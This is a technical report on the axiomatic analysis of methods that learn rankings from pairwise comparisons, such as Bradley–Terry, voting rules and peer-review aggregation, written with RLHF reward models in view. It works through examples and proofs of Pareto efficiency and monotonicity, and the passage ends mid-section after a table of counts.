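# Axiomatic analysis of learning from pairwise comparisons before RLHF

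## How rankings are learned from pairwise comparisons, and what an axiom asks of the result

Learning from pairwise comparisons means turning many answers to the question "which of these two is better?" into a single ranking, or into a number for each option. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a statistical method for this in 1927, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published another in 1929. People now use descendants of these methods to rate chess players, study consumer choice and train language models. Unlike statisticians, social choice theorists, who study how groups reach collective decisions from individual opinions, judge procedures by axioms. These are conditions that any acceptable procedure should meet, and the theorists prove which procedures meet them. Axiomatic analysis of learning from pairwise comparisons applies this approach to the statistical methods.

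Interest in the question has grown with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and a training algorithm adjusts the model towards answers with high reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits the method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, but researchers began to apply social choice axioms to it only in 2023. In this report, "before RLHF" means before that application. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, built their analysis of reward functions on *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), who had kidney allocation and food donation in mind.

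### The data and the model

A comparison dataset records, for every ordered pair of alternatives x and y, the number of times x beat y, written #{x ≻ y}. It does not record who gave which answer. One pair may have hundreds of comparisons and another none, whereas in an election with full ranked ballots every voter compares every pair.

A random utility model gives each alternative x a fixed utility β_x and treats every answer as a noisy reading of it. When someone compares x with y, the model adds an independent random error to each utility, and the person picks whichever total is higher. The chance that x wins then depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

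Pr(x beats y) = F(β_x − β_y)

Here F is an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1, with F(d) + F(−d) = 1, so two alternatives of equal utility each win half the time. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the errors follow a normal distribution and F is the normal cumulative distribution function. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A utility gap of 1 means a win rate of 84% in the first model and 73% in the second, so the two models' utilities are on different scales. Newman (2023) notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that if the average alternative has utility 0 in the Bradley–Terry model, e^(β_x) is the odds that x beats it.

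To fit the model one looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. In logarithms, the quantity to maximise is

L(β) = Σ #{x ≻ y} · ln F(β_x − β_y)

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. The maximiser is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). Adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing, so one alternative gets the value 0 by convention.

With two alternatives, the fit is exact. If a beats b in three comparisons out of four, the estimated gap is where F equals 0.75, which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 under Bradley–Terry and about 0.67 under Thurstone–Mosteller. With three alternatives, the gap between a and c has to equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. In real data, the gaps estimated from each pair separately rarely add up this way, so the fitted model is a compromise between pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, setting the derivative of L to zero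 shows that each alternative's total wins in the data equal the total the fitted model predicts. The predicted wins for individual pairs can be off, as long as the errors for each alternative sum to zero.

### The same procedure as a loss function

Machine learning researchers usually describe this fit as minimising binary cross-entropy loss. For one comparison that x won, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is ln F(β_x − β_y) = −ln(1 + e^(β_y − β_x)). Maximising L is therefore the same as minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^z) over all comparisons, where z is the loser's fitted utility minus the winner's. Ge and colleagues use this identity to treat reward-model training as one of a family of loss-based rules. The loss on a single comparison is about 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when the loser is ahead by 2. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap between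 the two utilities lowers the loss even on a comparison that the fit already gets right.

So "Bradley–Terry model" and "cross-entropy loss on utility differences" refer to the same procedure, and any axiom that fails for one fails for the other. Any random utility model yields a loss in this way, −ln F(−z), but not every loss comes from such a model. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z), is common in ranking, but no F produces it, because the implied probabilities of the two possible answers would have to sum to 1, and at z = 1 they sum to about 1.14. Rescaling the loss doesn't help. Fitting utilities with hinge loss is therefore an aggregation procedure with no underlying noise model, but one can still ask which axioms it satisfies.

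### When there is no estimate

Suppose a beats b three times and loses to b once, while a and b each beat c twice and c never wins. Lowering β_c, however low it already is, increases the four likelihood terms that involve c and leaves the terms for a against b unchanged. The likelihood therefore keeps rising towards a bound that it never reaches, so no maximum likelihood estimate exists.

L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for Bradley–Terry estimates to be finite in 1957. Hunter (2004) restates it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*: however the alternatives are split into two non-empty groups, some member of the second group must have beaten some member of the first. This is the same as requiring that a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever x has beaten y be strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from every alternative to every other. In the example, the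 condition fails because no arrow leaves c. Adding one comparison in which c beats b satisfies it, and the estimates become roughly 1.35 for a, 0 for b and −0.97 for c. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, proved that the same condition keeps the estimates finite for a wider class of random utility models fitted to rankings, including those with normal errors.

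Noothigattu and colleagues treat the existence and uniqueness of the estimate separately. If the alternatives fall into two sets that were never compared with each other, each set may have a good estimate of its own, but shifting every value in one set by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. Assuming that an estimate exists and that F is strictly log-concave, meaning that ln F is strictly concave, they show that the estimate is unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected. Both the logistic and the normal F are strictly log-concave. This property also makes the fit computationally easy, because any local maximum of L is a global maximum.

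This is a problem for axiomatic work because an axiom is supposed to cover every dataset, and maximum likelihood gives no estimate for some. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), one referee raised the case where a beats b, a beats everything else, and everything else beats b. All the evidence favours a over b, but there is no estimate to rank them. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the problem by stating monotonicity only for datasets with unique estimates. Ge and colleagues accept any ranking whose utilities come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss, which gives a, b, c in the example above. Newman adds a prior equivalent to one invented win and one invented loss for each player against an average opponent, which ensures that a finite maximum always exists.

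### Voting rules and axioms

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the axiomatic method its modern form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he asked which methods in a whole class of possible aggregation methods satisfied certain conditions, instead of studying one voting system at a time. He proved that, for three or more alternatives, no method of combining the preferences of two or more people satisfies all of five conditions at once, though each looks reasonable.

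A few voting rules and concepts recur throughout the literature, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows most of them. Of 21 voters, 3 rank four candidates in the order A, B, C, D; 5 rank them A, C, B, D; 7 rank them B, D, C, A; and 6 rank them C, B, D, A. Each row of the table shows how many voters prefer one candidate to each of the others.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Total votes won | Contests won |
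|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 | 3 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 | 1 |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Here, the Condorcet winner is C, though it beats B by a single vote.

There may be no such winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of a group ranks x over y over z, another third ranks y over z over x, and the last third ranks z over x over y. Then two-thirds of the group prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x.

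The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative, then orders the alternatives by total points. An alternative's total equals the number of votes it wins across all its head-to-head contests, so the Borda order is B, C, A, D.

Copeland's rule ranks alternatives by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which gives the order C, B, D, A. The size of a victory doesn't matter, so B gets no extra credit for beating D unanimously.

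Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' individual pairwise preferences. When the majority preferences form a ranking, as they do here with C, B, D, A, Kemeny's rule selects that ranking. In general, though, the Kemeny ranking is very hard to compute.

Two of these rules are themselves maximum likelihood estimates. Condorcet assumed that there is a true ranking and that each voter's verdict on each pair agrees with it with a fixed probability p above one half. The more verdicts a ranking agrees with, the more probable it makes the data, so the maximum likelihood ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's. Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that using a single p for all pairs ignores the strength of preferences, which random utility models capture.

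Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the 126 comparisons in the same ballots, 21 for each pair, gives Borda's order. The fitted model must reproduce each candidate's total wins, and because every pair is compared equally often, a candidate with more total wins must have a higher utility. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* traces this equivalence to work from 2009. The same comparisons therefore put C first under one noise model and B first under the other. Both rankings are maximum likelihood estimates, so whoever chooses the noise model also chooses a voting rule, knowingly or not.

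Noothigattu and colleagues examine four axioms for procedures that take pairwise comparisons as input. Informally:

- Pareto efficiency: if the data favour a over b throughout, the output does not rank a below b. The precise meaning of "throughout" varies between papers, and results depend on it.
- Monotonicity: extra comparisons in which a beats b never lower a, and never raise b, relative to any alternative.
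- Pairwise majority consistency (PMC): if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the output is that ranking.
- Separability: if two datasets each lead to a above b, so does the dataset that results from merging them.

In the example PMC requires C, B, D, A. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules deliver it and Borda's doesn't.

### Why hold an estimator to axioms

Maximum likelihood estimation can be justified without axioms. If every answer came from one random utility model with fixed utilities, the estimate would converge to those utilities given enough well-spread comparisons, and there would be little reason to ask whether it agrees with majority preferences. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a similar justification for majority voting. If jurors judge a matter of fact independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority of a large jury is almost certainly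 right.

Both arguments assume that the comparisons have correct answers. The noise model describes one person who perceives fixed utilities imprecisely. In practice, the comparisons usually come from many people, and researchers pool them into one dataset, partly to ask less of each person and partly to gain accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues call the assumption that one model can stand for a whole group a "leap of faith". Their main example is a study that pooled strangers' answers about which patient should receive a kidney.

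Pooled comparisons can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when each person's answers fit it exactly. Suppose two thirds of people have utilities 2, 0 and −2 for a, b and c, the remaining third have −2, 0 and 2, and everyone answers with the probabilities the model predicts. In the pooled data, a beats b 62.7% of the time, b beats c 62.7% of the time, and a beats c 66.1% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict 73.8% for the third. More data won't close this gap, because it isn't sampling error. The estimate will still converge to the utilities that give the pooled frequencies the highest likelihood, but no theorem about estimation implies that those utilities fairly summarize what the group wants.

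Axioms refer only to the dataset and the output, so whether a method satisfies them does not depend on how the answers were produced. Noothigattu and colleagues treat a proof that the MLE satisfies standard axioms as a form of robustness, because it guarantees against pathological behaviour when the statistical assumptions are false. They see some use for such a proof even when each person gets a separate model, since it can convince people that the method learns their preferences sensibly. Ge and colleagues argue instead that the axiomatic approach may suit questions on which people legitimately disagree because their values differ.

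Not every axiom is binding. Arrow's theorem shows that reasonable conditions can be jointly impossible, and Noothigattu and colleagues regard Pareto efficiency and monotonicity as crucial but PMC and separability as less universally desirable. Whether an axiom should hold depends largely on what the comparisons are about. A chess player who lost narrowly to one rival but beat everyone else decisively may well be the stronger of the two, so it is appropriate for an estimator to rank him first despite the head-to-head record. But if the alternatives are patients and the comparisons are votes, the people in an overridden majority can reasonably ask what information justified overriding them.

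## Axioms for scoring methods, estimators and loss functions before 2020

Economists wrote axioms for sports tournaments decades before anyone applied axioms to fitted utilities. Ariel Rubinstein's *Ranking the Participants in a Tournament* (1980) deals with tournaments in which every player meets every other player once and no match ends in a draw. Rubinstein proved that counting wins is the only ranking method that satisfies three axioms:

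- Anonymity: the ranking does not depend on the players' names.
- Positive responsiveness: if a stands level with b or higher, and one of a's losses then becomes a win, a ends up strictly above b.
- Independence of irrelevant matches: the order of a and b does not depend on matches between other players.

A three-player example shows how the axioms combine. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. If each player takes the next one's name, the results are unchanged, so anonymity forces a three-way tie. Now suppose a beat c instead, which makes the win totals 2, 1 and 0. Player a was level with b and has gained a win, so a must now rank above b. Player b must also rank above c. If c were level with b or higher, giving c back the win over a would put c strictly above b, but that restores the cycle, in which they tie. The independence axiom is not needed here, because every match among three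 players involves at least one of the two being compared, but it is needed for larger tournaments.

Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) considered a tournament with several rounds, in each of which every player meets every other player once. They observed that ranking the players is the same problem as ranking alternatives from votes, with each round treated as a voter. Counting wins then becomes the Borda count, which they characterised with a monotonicity axiom in place of a condition that H. P. Young had used in an earlier characterisation.

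### When players face different opponents

Counting wins makes sense when everyone faces the same opponents. If a has beaten three beginners and b has beaten three grandmasters, both have three wins, and the evidence for ranking b higher comes from matches that neither of them played. Independence of irrelevant matches rules out using that evidence, so most people would reject this axiom, on which Rubinstein's theorem depends, for a typical comparison dataset.

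González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, tested ranking methods on this more general kind of tournament, where pairs may meet any number of times, matches may end in draws, and results may be fractions, for instance when some matches carry more weight. They found that maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry was among the methods that did best on their list of properties, and that generalised row sum, a less known method, also did well. The table describes four of their methods and adds two properties that readers can check from the definitions.

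| Method | How it rates a player | Reversing every result reverses the ranking | Agrees with counting wins if all pairs meet equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (Bradley–Terry) | Utilities that make the observed results most probable | yes | yes |
| Least squares | Average rating of the player's opponents, plus a term for the player's own share of the points | yes | yes |
| Generalised row sum | Wins minus losses, with a partial correction for the opponents' ratings | yes | yes |
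| Fair bets | Rating times number of losses equals the summed ratings of the players beaten, counted once per win | no | no |

The working paper *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011) introduced recursive Buchholz as a new method, named after a tie-break rule in chess, and ranked it joint first with maximum likelihood. By 2014 the same researchers had shown that the method could be rewritten as a form of least squares.

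The agreement between maximum likelihood and counting wins is much older: González-Díaz and colleagues credit Zermelo with establishing it in 1929.

Inversion requires that reversing every result also reverses the ranking. According to Csató (2014), González-Díaz and colleagues see the failure of this property as the main weakness of fair bets. Suppose three players meet four times per pair. Player a beats b by 3 to 1, a and c split their matches 2 to 2, and b beats c by 4 to 0, so a and b have five wins each. The fair bets ratings are in the ratio 18 : 14 : 6, which puts a ahead of b. (For a, the condition in the table reads 18 × 3 = 3 × 14 + 2 × 6.) If wins and losses are swapped in every match, the ratio becomes 10 : 6 : 22. Player c moves from last to first, as inversion requires, but a stays ahead of b when it should fall behind.

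Maximum likelihood can't do this. Because F(d) + F(−d) = 1, negating every utility gives the reversed data the same likelihood that the original data had under the original utilities. In the example, a and b tie in both the original and the reversed data.

### Monotonicity from the Bradley–Terry equations

All four methods respond properly when a player's results improve. González-Díaz and colleagues considered moving points from player b to player a in the matches between them, with the number of matches fixed. For least squares and fair bets, they used matrix algebra to prove that a's rating rises, b's falls, and no third player gains on a. Noothigattu and colleagues report that, for Bradley–Terry, González-Díaz and colleagues worked from the first-order conditions of the likelihood.

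Those conditions say that each alternative's actual wins equal its expected wins:

W_x = Σ_y n_xy · F(β_x − β_y)

where W_x is the number of comparisons x has won and n_xy is the number of comparisons between x and y. Suppose one comparison between a and b changes from a win for b to a win for a. W_a goes up by one, W_b goes down by one, and every other total stays where it was.

Suppose that after the model is refit, the alternative whose utility rose the most is some x other than a. Then x's lead over each opponent has grown or stayed the same, so its expected wins can't have fallen, and they have increased if any opponent rose by less than x. But x's actual wins have not increased, so every alternative compared with x must have risen by exactly as much as x. The same reasoning applies to each of those alternatives and, because the comparison graph is connected, eventually reaches a. Hence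 nothing rises more than a. A symmetric argument shows that nothing falls more than b.

Adding a new comparison in which a beats b has the same effect as changing an old one, because it adds one full win for a but raises a's expected wins under the model by only a fraction, F(β_a − β_b).

Monotonicity therefore holds. The argument relies on Bradley–Terry matching total wins, which other random utility models generally don't do. Noothigattu and colleagues say the 2014 proof does not extend to those models, and they proved the general theorem separately in 2020.

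González-Díaz and colleagues consider only tournaments that satisfy Ford's condition, so that all the ratings exist, but they mention an example from Pavel Chebotarev in which the condition fails and one might still want a ranking. Among players 1 to n, each has beaten everyone with a higher number, and player n + 1 has played a single match, a win over player n. Players 1 and n + 1 both have perfect records. One could say that they are incomparable, or that player 1, who has beaten n − 1 opponents, is plainly stronger than someone who has beaten only the weakest of them.

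They also decline to apply their axioms to rankings of scientific journals by citations, even though the data form the same kind of matrix. A win for a over b is good for a and bad for b, whereas a citation from b to a is good for a but not necessarily bad for b, so monotonicity as they define it would make no sense for citations.

### Estimators for full rankings

In voting theory, Noothigattu and colleagues date the meeting of the statistical and axiomatic approaches to 2014, when Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia published *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*. The tournament literature, however, had been testing maximum likelihood against axioms since at least 2011. In 2012, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia had compared how well different noise models fitted election data and a survey of sushi preferences. Normal errors fitted better than Gumbel errors, which give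 the ranking version of Bradley–Terry, as long as the dataset was not too small. In 2014, the three researchers asked which axioms the resulting voting rules satisfy.

In this work, each voter provides a full ranking. The analyst specifies a noise model, a set of possible decisions and a loss for each wrong decision, then chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss. The 2014 paper compares two such Bayesian estimators with Kemeny's rule, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

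The estimator for Condorcet's model, in which each verdict is right with probability p, is easy to work out by hand. If a beats x by m votes, and both orders were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a really is better than x is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

Multiplying these numbers over all of a's opponents gives the probability that a is better than all of them. The estimator picks the alternative with the highest product.

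In the 21 ballots from the previous section's table, C beats every other candidate but beats B by only one vote. If p is 0.6, the products are about 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B, so C wins. If p is 0.52, they are about 0.20 for C and 0.24 for B, so B wins. When voters are barely better than chance, a one-vote victory is hardly evidence, but B's unanimous victory over D still is. So whether this estimator chooses the Condorcet winner can depend on how reliable we assume the voters are. *Bayesian Estimators as Voting Rules* (Xia, 2016) proves that no Bayesian estimator satisfies a strict version of the Condorcet criterion.

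Monotonicity is easy to prove here. An extra vote for a over b raises one factor in a's product, lowers one factor in b's and doesn't change the other products, so if a was winning, a still wins. The proof for Kemeny's rule is about as simple. The rule scores each ranking by the number of pairwise comparisons that agree with it. If a voter moves a up past b, every ranking with a above b gains one point and every ranking with b above a loses one. A ranking with a at the top gains one point, the most any ranking can gain, so if it was the best before, it is still the best.

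In a random utility model, one cannot update each candidate's score separately. Raising β_a and lowering β_b changes how well the model fits the comparisons of a and b with c, so β_c has to change, which affects the fit to the comparisons of c with d, and so on. A proof of monotonicity therefore has to account for all the utilities at once.

The data also differ. Full rankings cover every pair equally often and contain no cycles within an individual's answers, so a theorem about full rankings does not extend to uneven pairwise data. For both reasons, Noothigattu and colleagues could not directly apply the 2014 and 2016 results.

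### Numbers instead of verdicts

In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015) and *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016), Vincent Conitzer and co-authors use a different kind of comparison, in which voters state how bad one activity is in units of another. For example, a voter might say that using a gallon of petrol is as bad as sending two bags of rubbish to landfill. The task is to combine these statements into one set of exchange rates for society.

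Taking the median for each pair, the obvious method, can produce exchange rates that contradict each other even when each voter's own rates are consistent. Suppose three voters compare petrol, rubbish and forest clearing.

| | One gallon, in bags | One bag, in m² of forest | One gallon, in m² of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 8 |

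Each voter's first two numbers multiply to give the third, but the medians don't follow this rule. If a gallon is worth two bags and each bag is worth two square metres, a gallon should be worth four square metres, but the median is eight. Bradley–Terry fits have the same difficulty when the gaps estimated from separate pairs fail to add up, because the logarithm of an exchange rate behaves like a utility gap.

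The 2016 paper introduces a family of rules that choose the consistent exchange rates with the smallest total distance from the voters' answers. It shows that these rules are maximum likelihood estimates under suitable noise, and uses axioms to single out the rule that measures distance between logarithms.

A good reason to favour the logarithm is that changing units doesn't affect the distances between answers. If society measures petrol in litres instead of gallons, every answer about petrol is multiplied by the same constant, which shifts all the logarithms equally. Reversing the question doesn't affect the distances either. On an ordinary scale, if voters value a gallon in bags, the answers "eight bags" and "one bag" are 7 apart, but if they value a bag in gallons, the same two opinions become 1/8 and 1, which are only 7/8 apart. On a logarithmic scale, they are three doublings apart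 in both cases.

In the example, the smallest possible total distance, measured in doublings, is 10. The rates (2, 2, 4), (2, 4, 8) and (4, 2, 8) all achieve it. Each removes the contradiction by changing one of the medians by a factor of two, but the rule doesn't determine which median to change, so a separate tie-breaking rule is needed.

Averaging the logarithms would avoid both the contradiction and the tie, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But a single voter could then move society's exchange rate as far as she liked by giving an absurd answer, which the median largely prevents.

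### Choosing a loss function by axioms

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) includes resistance to this kind of manipulation as one of its three axioms. Its data are conference reviews rather than comparisons. Each reviewer scores a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality and also gives an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it.

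Conferences have tried to fix this with rules. In 2013, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence told reviewers how to turn scores on eight criteria into a recommendation. A paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any was a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored this rule, under which a dull but clearly written paper could count as a strong accept.

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia proposed to learn the conversion from the reviews themselves. Write x_ia for the criterion scores that reviewer i gives paper a, and y_ia for the overall recommendation. Among all functions f that never give a lower recommendation for higher criterion scores, they choose the one that minimises

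L(p,q) = ( Σ_i [ Σ_a |y_ia − f(x_ia)|^p ]^(q/p) )^(1/q)

The exponent p controls how the errors on one reviewer's papers combine into a total, and q controls how the reviewers' totals combine. With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all absolute errors. As q grows, the reviewers who disagree most with f count for more, and at q = ∞ only the largest total matters. If several functions tie, the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squared values.

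There is no correct recommendation to test p and q against, so they have to be chosen using axioms. The axioms apply to an idealised case in which every reviewer reviews every paper and all reviewers agree on each paper's criterion scores, so they disagree only about the overall recommendation.

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives it that recommendation too.
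- Efficiency: if paper a's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as paper b's, then f does not put a below b.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the results closer to her own opinions by misreporting them.

Their theorem is that L(p,q) satisfies all three if and only if p = q = 1.

One direction of the proof is short. With p = q = 1, the total error splits into a separate sum for each paper, and the median of the recommendations for that paper minimises its sum. With an even number of reviewers, the tie-break takes the lower of the two middle values. If all reviewers agree, the median is their shared recommendation. Raising some recommendations can't lower the median. A reviewer whose opinion is below the median can move it only by reporting a value above it, which takes the result further from her view.

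The proof of the other direction gives a counterexample for each case in which p or q differs from 1. Suppose q is greater than 1 and two reviewers give a single paper scores of 1 and 0. The result is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead, the result is 1, which is the score she wanted.

Suppose next that q = 1 and p = ∞, so that only each reviewer's largest error counts. One reviewer gives two papers 0 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. Both give the second paper a 1, but because they disagree about the first, the second paper's score can differ somewhat from 1 without increasing the loss. The tie-break then gives both papers 0.5.

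In the remaining case, q = 1 with p strictly between 1 and ∞, the losses can violate efficiency, which is surprising because they look reasonable. With p = 2, for example, three reviewers might give two papers the recommendations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first paper receives a 2 and two zeros and the second a 1 and two zeros, so efficiency requires the first to score at least as high as the second. But the method gives the first paper 0.25 and the second 0.30.

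The loss is the sum of straight-line distances from the point (f₁, f₂) to the three reviewers' points, and it is smallest at the Fermat point of the triangle they form. Each reviewer pulls on the result with the same force at any distance, and only the direction of the pull changes. When the first reviewer's point is at (1, 0), part of her pull lowers the second paper's score. As her point moves out to (2, 0) and beyond, her pull becomes almost purely horizontal and this effect weakens. Raising her score for the first paper therefore helps the second paper more than the first. However high she scores the first paper, its overall score never gets above 0.29, while the second paper's approaches 0.5.

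The case p = q pools all reviews and ignores who wrote each one. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia find it interesting that the axioms select a pooled rule from a family that also includes rules that distinguish between reviewers. They also considered learning a separate function for each reviewer and then combining them, but each reviewer writes too few reviews for this. In their data from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 1,725 reviewers wrote 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers.

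On those data, the papers L(1,1) ranked highest overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference accepted. As the study acknowledges, this overlap is weak evidence of which selection was better, because the method is meant to depart from the conference's practice. The fitted function was off by an average of 0.47 points per review on a scale of 1 to 10.

### What happens outside the idealised case

The organisers of AAAI 2022 reportedly used the method to find reviews whose overall recommendation fitted badly with their criterion scores. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) questions whether the method should be used in practice.

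They begin with a criticism that applies even in the idealised case, which is that medians can hide differences between papers. A paper with recommendations 8, 8, 3, 8 and a paper with 8, 8, 9, 8 both get an 8. So they propose a stronger axiom, consistency. If one paper's sorted recommendations are at least as high as another's in every position, and higher in at least one, it must score strictly higher. (This is unrelated to separability, which is sometimes also called consistency.) Every loss with p = q > 1 satisfies the axiom. With p = q = 2, the scores are averages, 6.75 and 8.25.

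But these losses aren't strategyproof, and Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. Suppose scores are averaged, and one reviewer thinks a paper deserves 5 while another gives it 6. The honest result is 5.5, but the first reviewer can bring it down to 5 by reporting 4. The proof shows that under any continuous method that responds to every improvement, some reviewer can gain by misreporting in this way. L(1,1) is strategyproof because much of what reviewers report doesn't affect its result.

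Their other results drop the assumption that reviewers agree on the criterion scores. Consensus, efficiency and strategyproofness then all fail, for every finite p and q. A single criterion is enough to show it:

| | Criterion score | Overall recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, paper a | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewer 1, paper b | 5 | 8 |
| Reviewer 2, paper a | 6 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2, paper b | 9 | 8 |

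Both reviewers recommend 4 for a and 8 for b. But f can't map a criterion score of 5 to 8 and a criterion score of 6 to 4. Under L(1,1), f maps both scores to the same value, which the tie-break sets at 4. Paper b now has a 4 and an 8 instead of two 8s, so its result falls below the 8 that both reviewers recommended.

This failure isn't very damaging, because the method exists to override recommendations that don't fit the criterion scores, and one should expect it to override some unanimous ones. Barceló and colleagues restate consensus and efficiency to apply only when the criterion scores agree or dominate as well, and L(1,1) satisfies both restated axioms. L(p,q) still violates their restated consistency axiom for every p and q greater than 1.

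They also show that the method is discontinuous, which is harder to excuse. Suppose there is a third reviewer, and reviewers 2 and 3 both score paper a at 6 on the criterion and recommend 4. For paper b, reviewer 1 gives a criterion score just below 6 and recommends 8, reviewer 2 gives a low score and recommends 4, and reviewer 3 gives a high score and recommends 8. The two reviews with a criterion score of 6 outnumber the one just below it, so the method changes reviewer 1's 8 to a 4. Paper b's recommendations are then 4, 4 and 8, with a median of 4. If reviewer 1 raises her criterion score to just above 6, which can be an arbitrarily small change, the conflict disappears, her 8 stands, and the median jumps to 8. A reviewer could exploit this, but the jump could also happen by chance, and the method was meant to make reviewing less arbitrary.

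Barceló and colleagues trace the problem to the fitting step, since it arises even with a single criterion. For p and q greater than 1, fitting a linear function to each reviewer and then combining the functions restores continuity, and also consistency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer. But it loses consensus, because a linear function can't reproduce every reviewer's recommendations exactly. Barceló and colleagues offer the linear version only as a proof of concept.

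## Unanimity and added comparisons: what maximum likelihood guarantees

By 2020, there was a proof that Bradley–Terry estimates are monotonic, meaning that they respond properly to added wins. The proof relied on the fitted model reproducing each alternative's total wins, which Thurstone–Mosteller generally doesn't do. Noothigattu and colleagues proved monotonicity for a large class of random utility models that includes both, and showed that maximum likelihood satisfies a form of Pareto efficiency.

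### Pareto efficiency

In an election, Pareto efficiency means that if every voter prefers a to b, the outcome should not put b above a. A comparison dataset doesn't record who answered, so the condition has to refer to counts. Noothigattu and colleagues reject the obvious version, which says that if a has beaten b and b has never beaten a, then a's estimated utility should be at least as high as b's. They reject it because of a dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The condition would require β_a ≥ β_b ≥ β_c ≥ β_a, so all three would have to tie despite a's 100 wins over b. The Bradley–Terry estimate is about 4.69 for a, 2.34 for c and 0 for b, which puts a well above b but contradicts the two single comparisons.

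Their own condition, Definition 3.1, demands more evidence before it applies. Suppose that

#{a ≻ b} > #{b ≻ a}

and that, for every other alternative x,

#{a ≻ x} > #{b ≻ x} and #{x ≻ a} < #{x ≻ b}.

If a leads b head to head, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third alternative, Pareto efficiency requires β_a ≥ β_b in every maximum likelihood estimate. In the cycle above, a and b don't meet this condition, because b has a win over c and a has none.

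Theorem 3.2 states that maximum likelihood satisfies this condition whenever F is strictly increasing. To prove it, suppose that some estimate has a and b the wrong way round, with β_a < β_b, and swap their values. Comparisons that involve neither of them keep the same likelihood. For each third alternative x, the swap changes the log-likelihood of a's and b's wins over x by

(#{a ≻ x} − #{b ≻ x}) · (ln F(β_b − β_x) − ln F(β_a − β_x)).

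Both factors are positive, the first by assumption and the second because F is increasing and β_b is the larger value. The swap gives the higher utility to the alternative with more wins. By the same calculation, it gives the lower utility to the alternative with more losses and improves the fit to the direct comparisons between a and b. The likelihood therefore rises, which is impossible if the original values maximised it.

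For example, suppose a beat b by 3 to 2, a beat x by 4 to 1, and b beat x by 3 to 2. Under Bradley–Terry, the utilities 0 for a, 1 for b and 0 for x have a log-likelihood of −11.6. Swapping the utilities of a and b raises the log-likelihood to −9.6.

The proof requires F to be strictly increasing, but it doesn't require log-concavity or a unique estimate. If F had flat stretches, the swap could leave the likelihood unchanged, and an estimate that ranks b above a could still maximize it. The theorem allows a and b to tie, but a tie is impossible if F has a positive slope everywhere, because raising a's utility slightly and lowering b's by the same amount would then increase the likelihood.

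The guarantee also holds whether or not a random utility model fits the data. In the earlier pool of two groups with opposite utilities, no single Bradley–Terry model matches the win rates, but a beats c more often than b does, and a wins most of its comparisons with b. If every pair is compared equally often, a must rank above b and, by the same reasoning, b must rank above c.

The swap requires that any alternative can be given any utility. If utilities must be a linear function of the alternatives' features, it may be impossible to swap two utilities without changing others, and Ge and colleagues found that Pareto efficiency can then fail.

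### Counts or win rates

The NeurIPS reviewers of Noothigattu and colleagues objected that Definition 3.1 compares raw counts and so fails to apply in some obvious cases. One of them gave this example:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100 | 1 |
| a and x | 2 | 100 |
| b and x | 1 | 99 |

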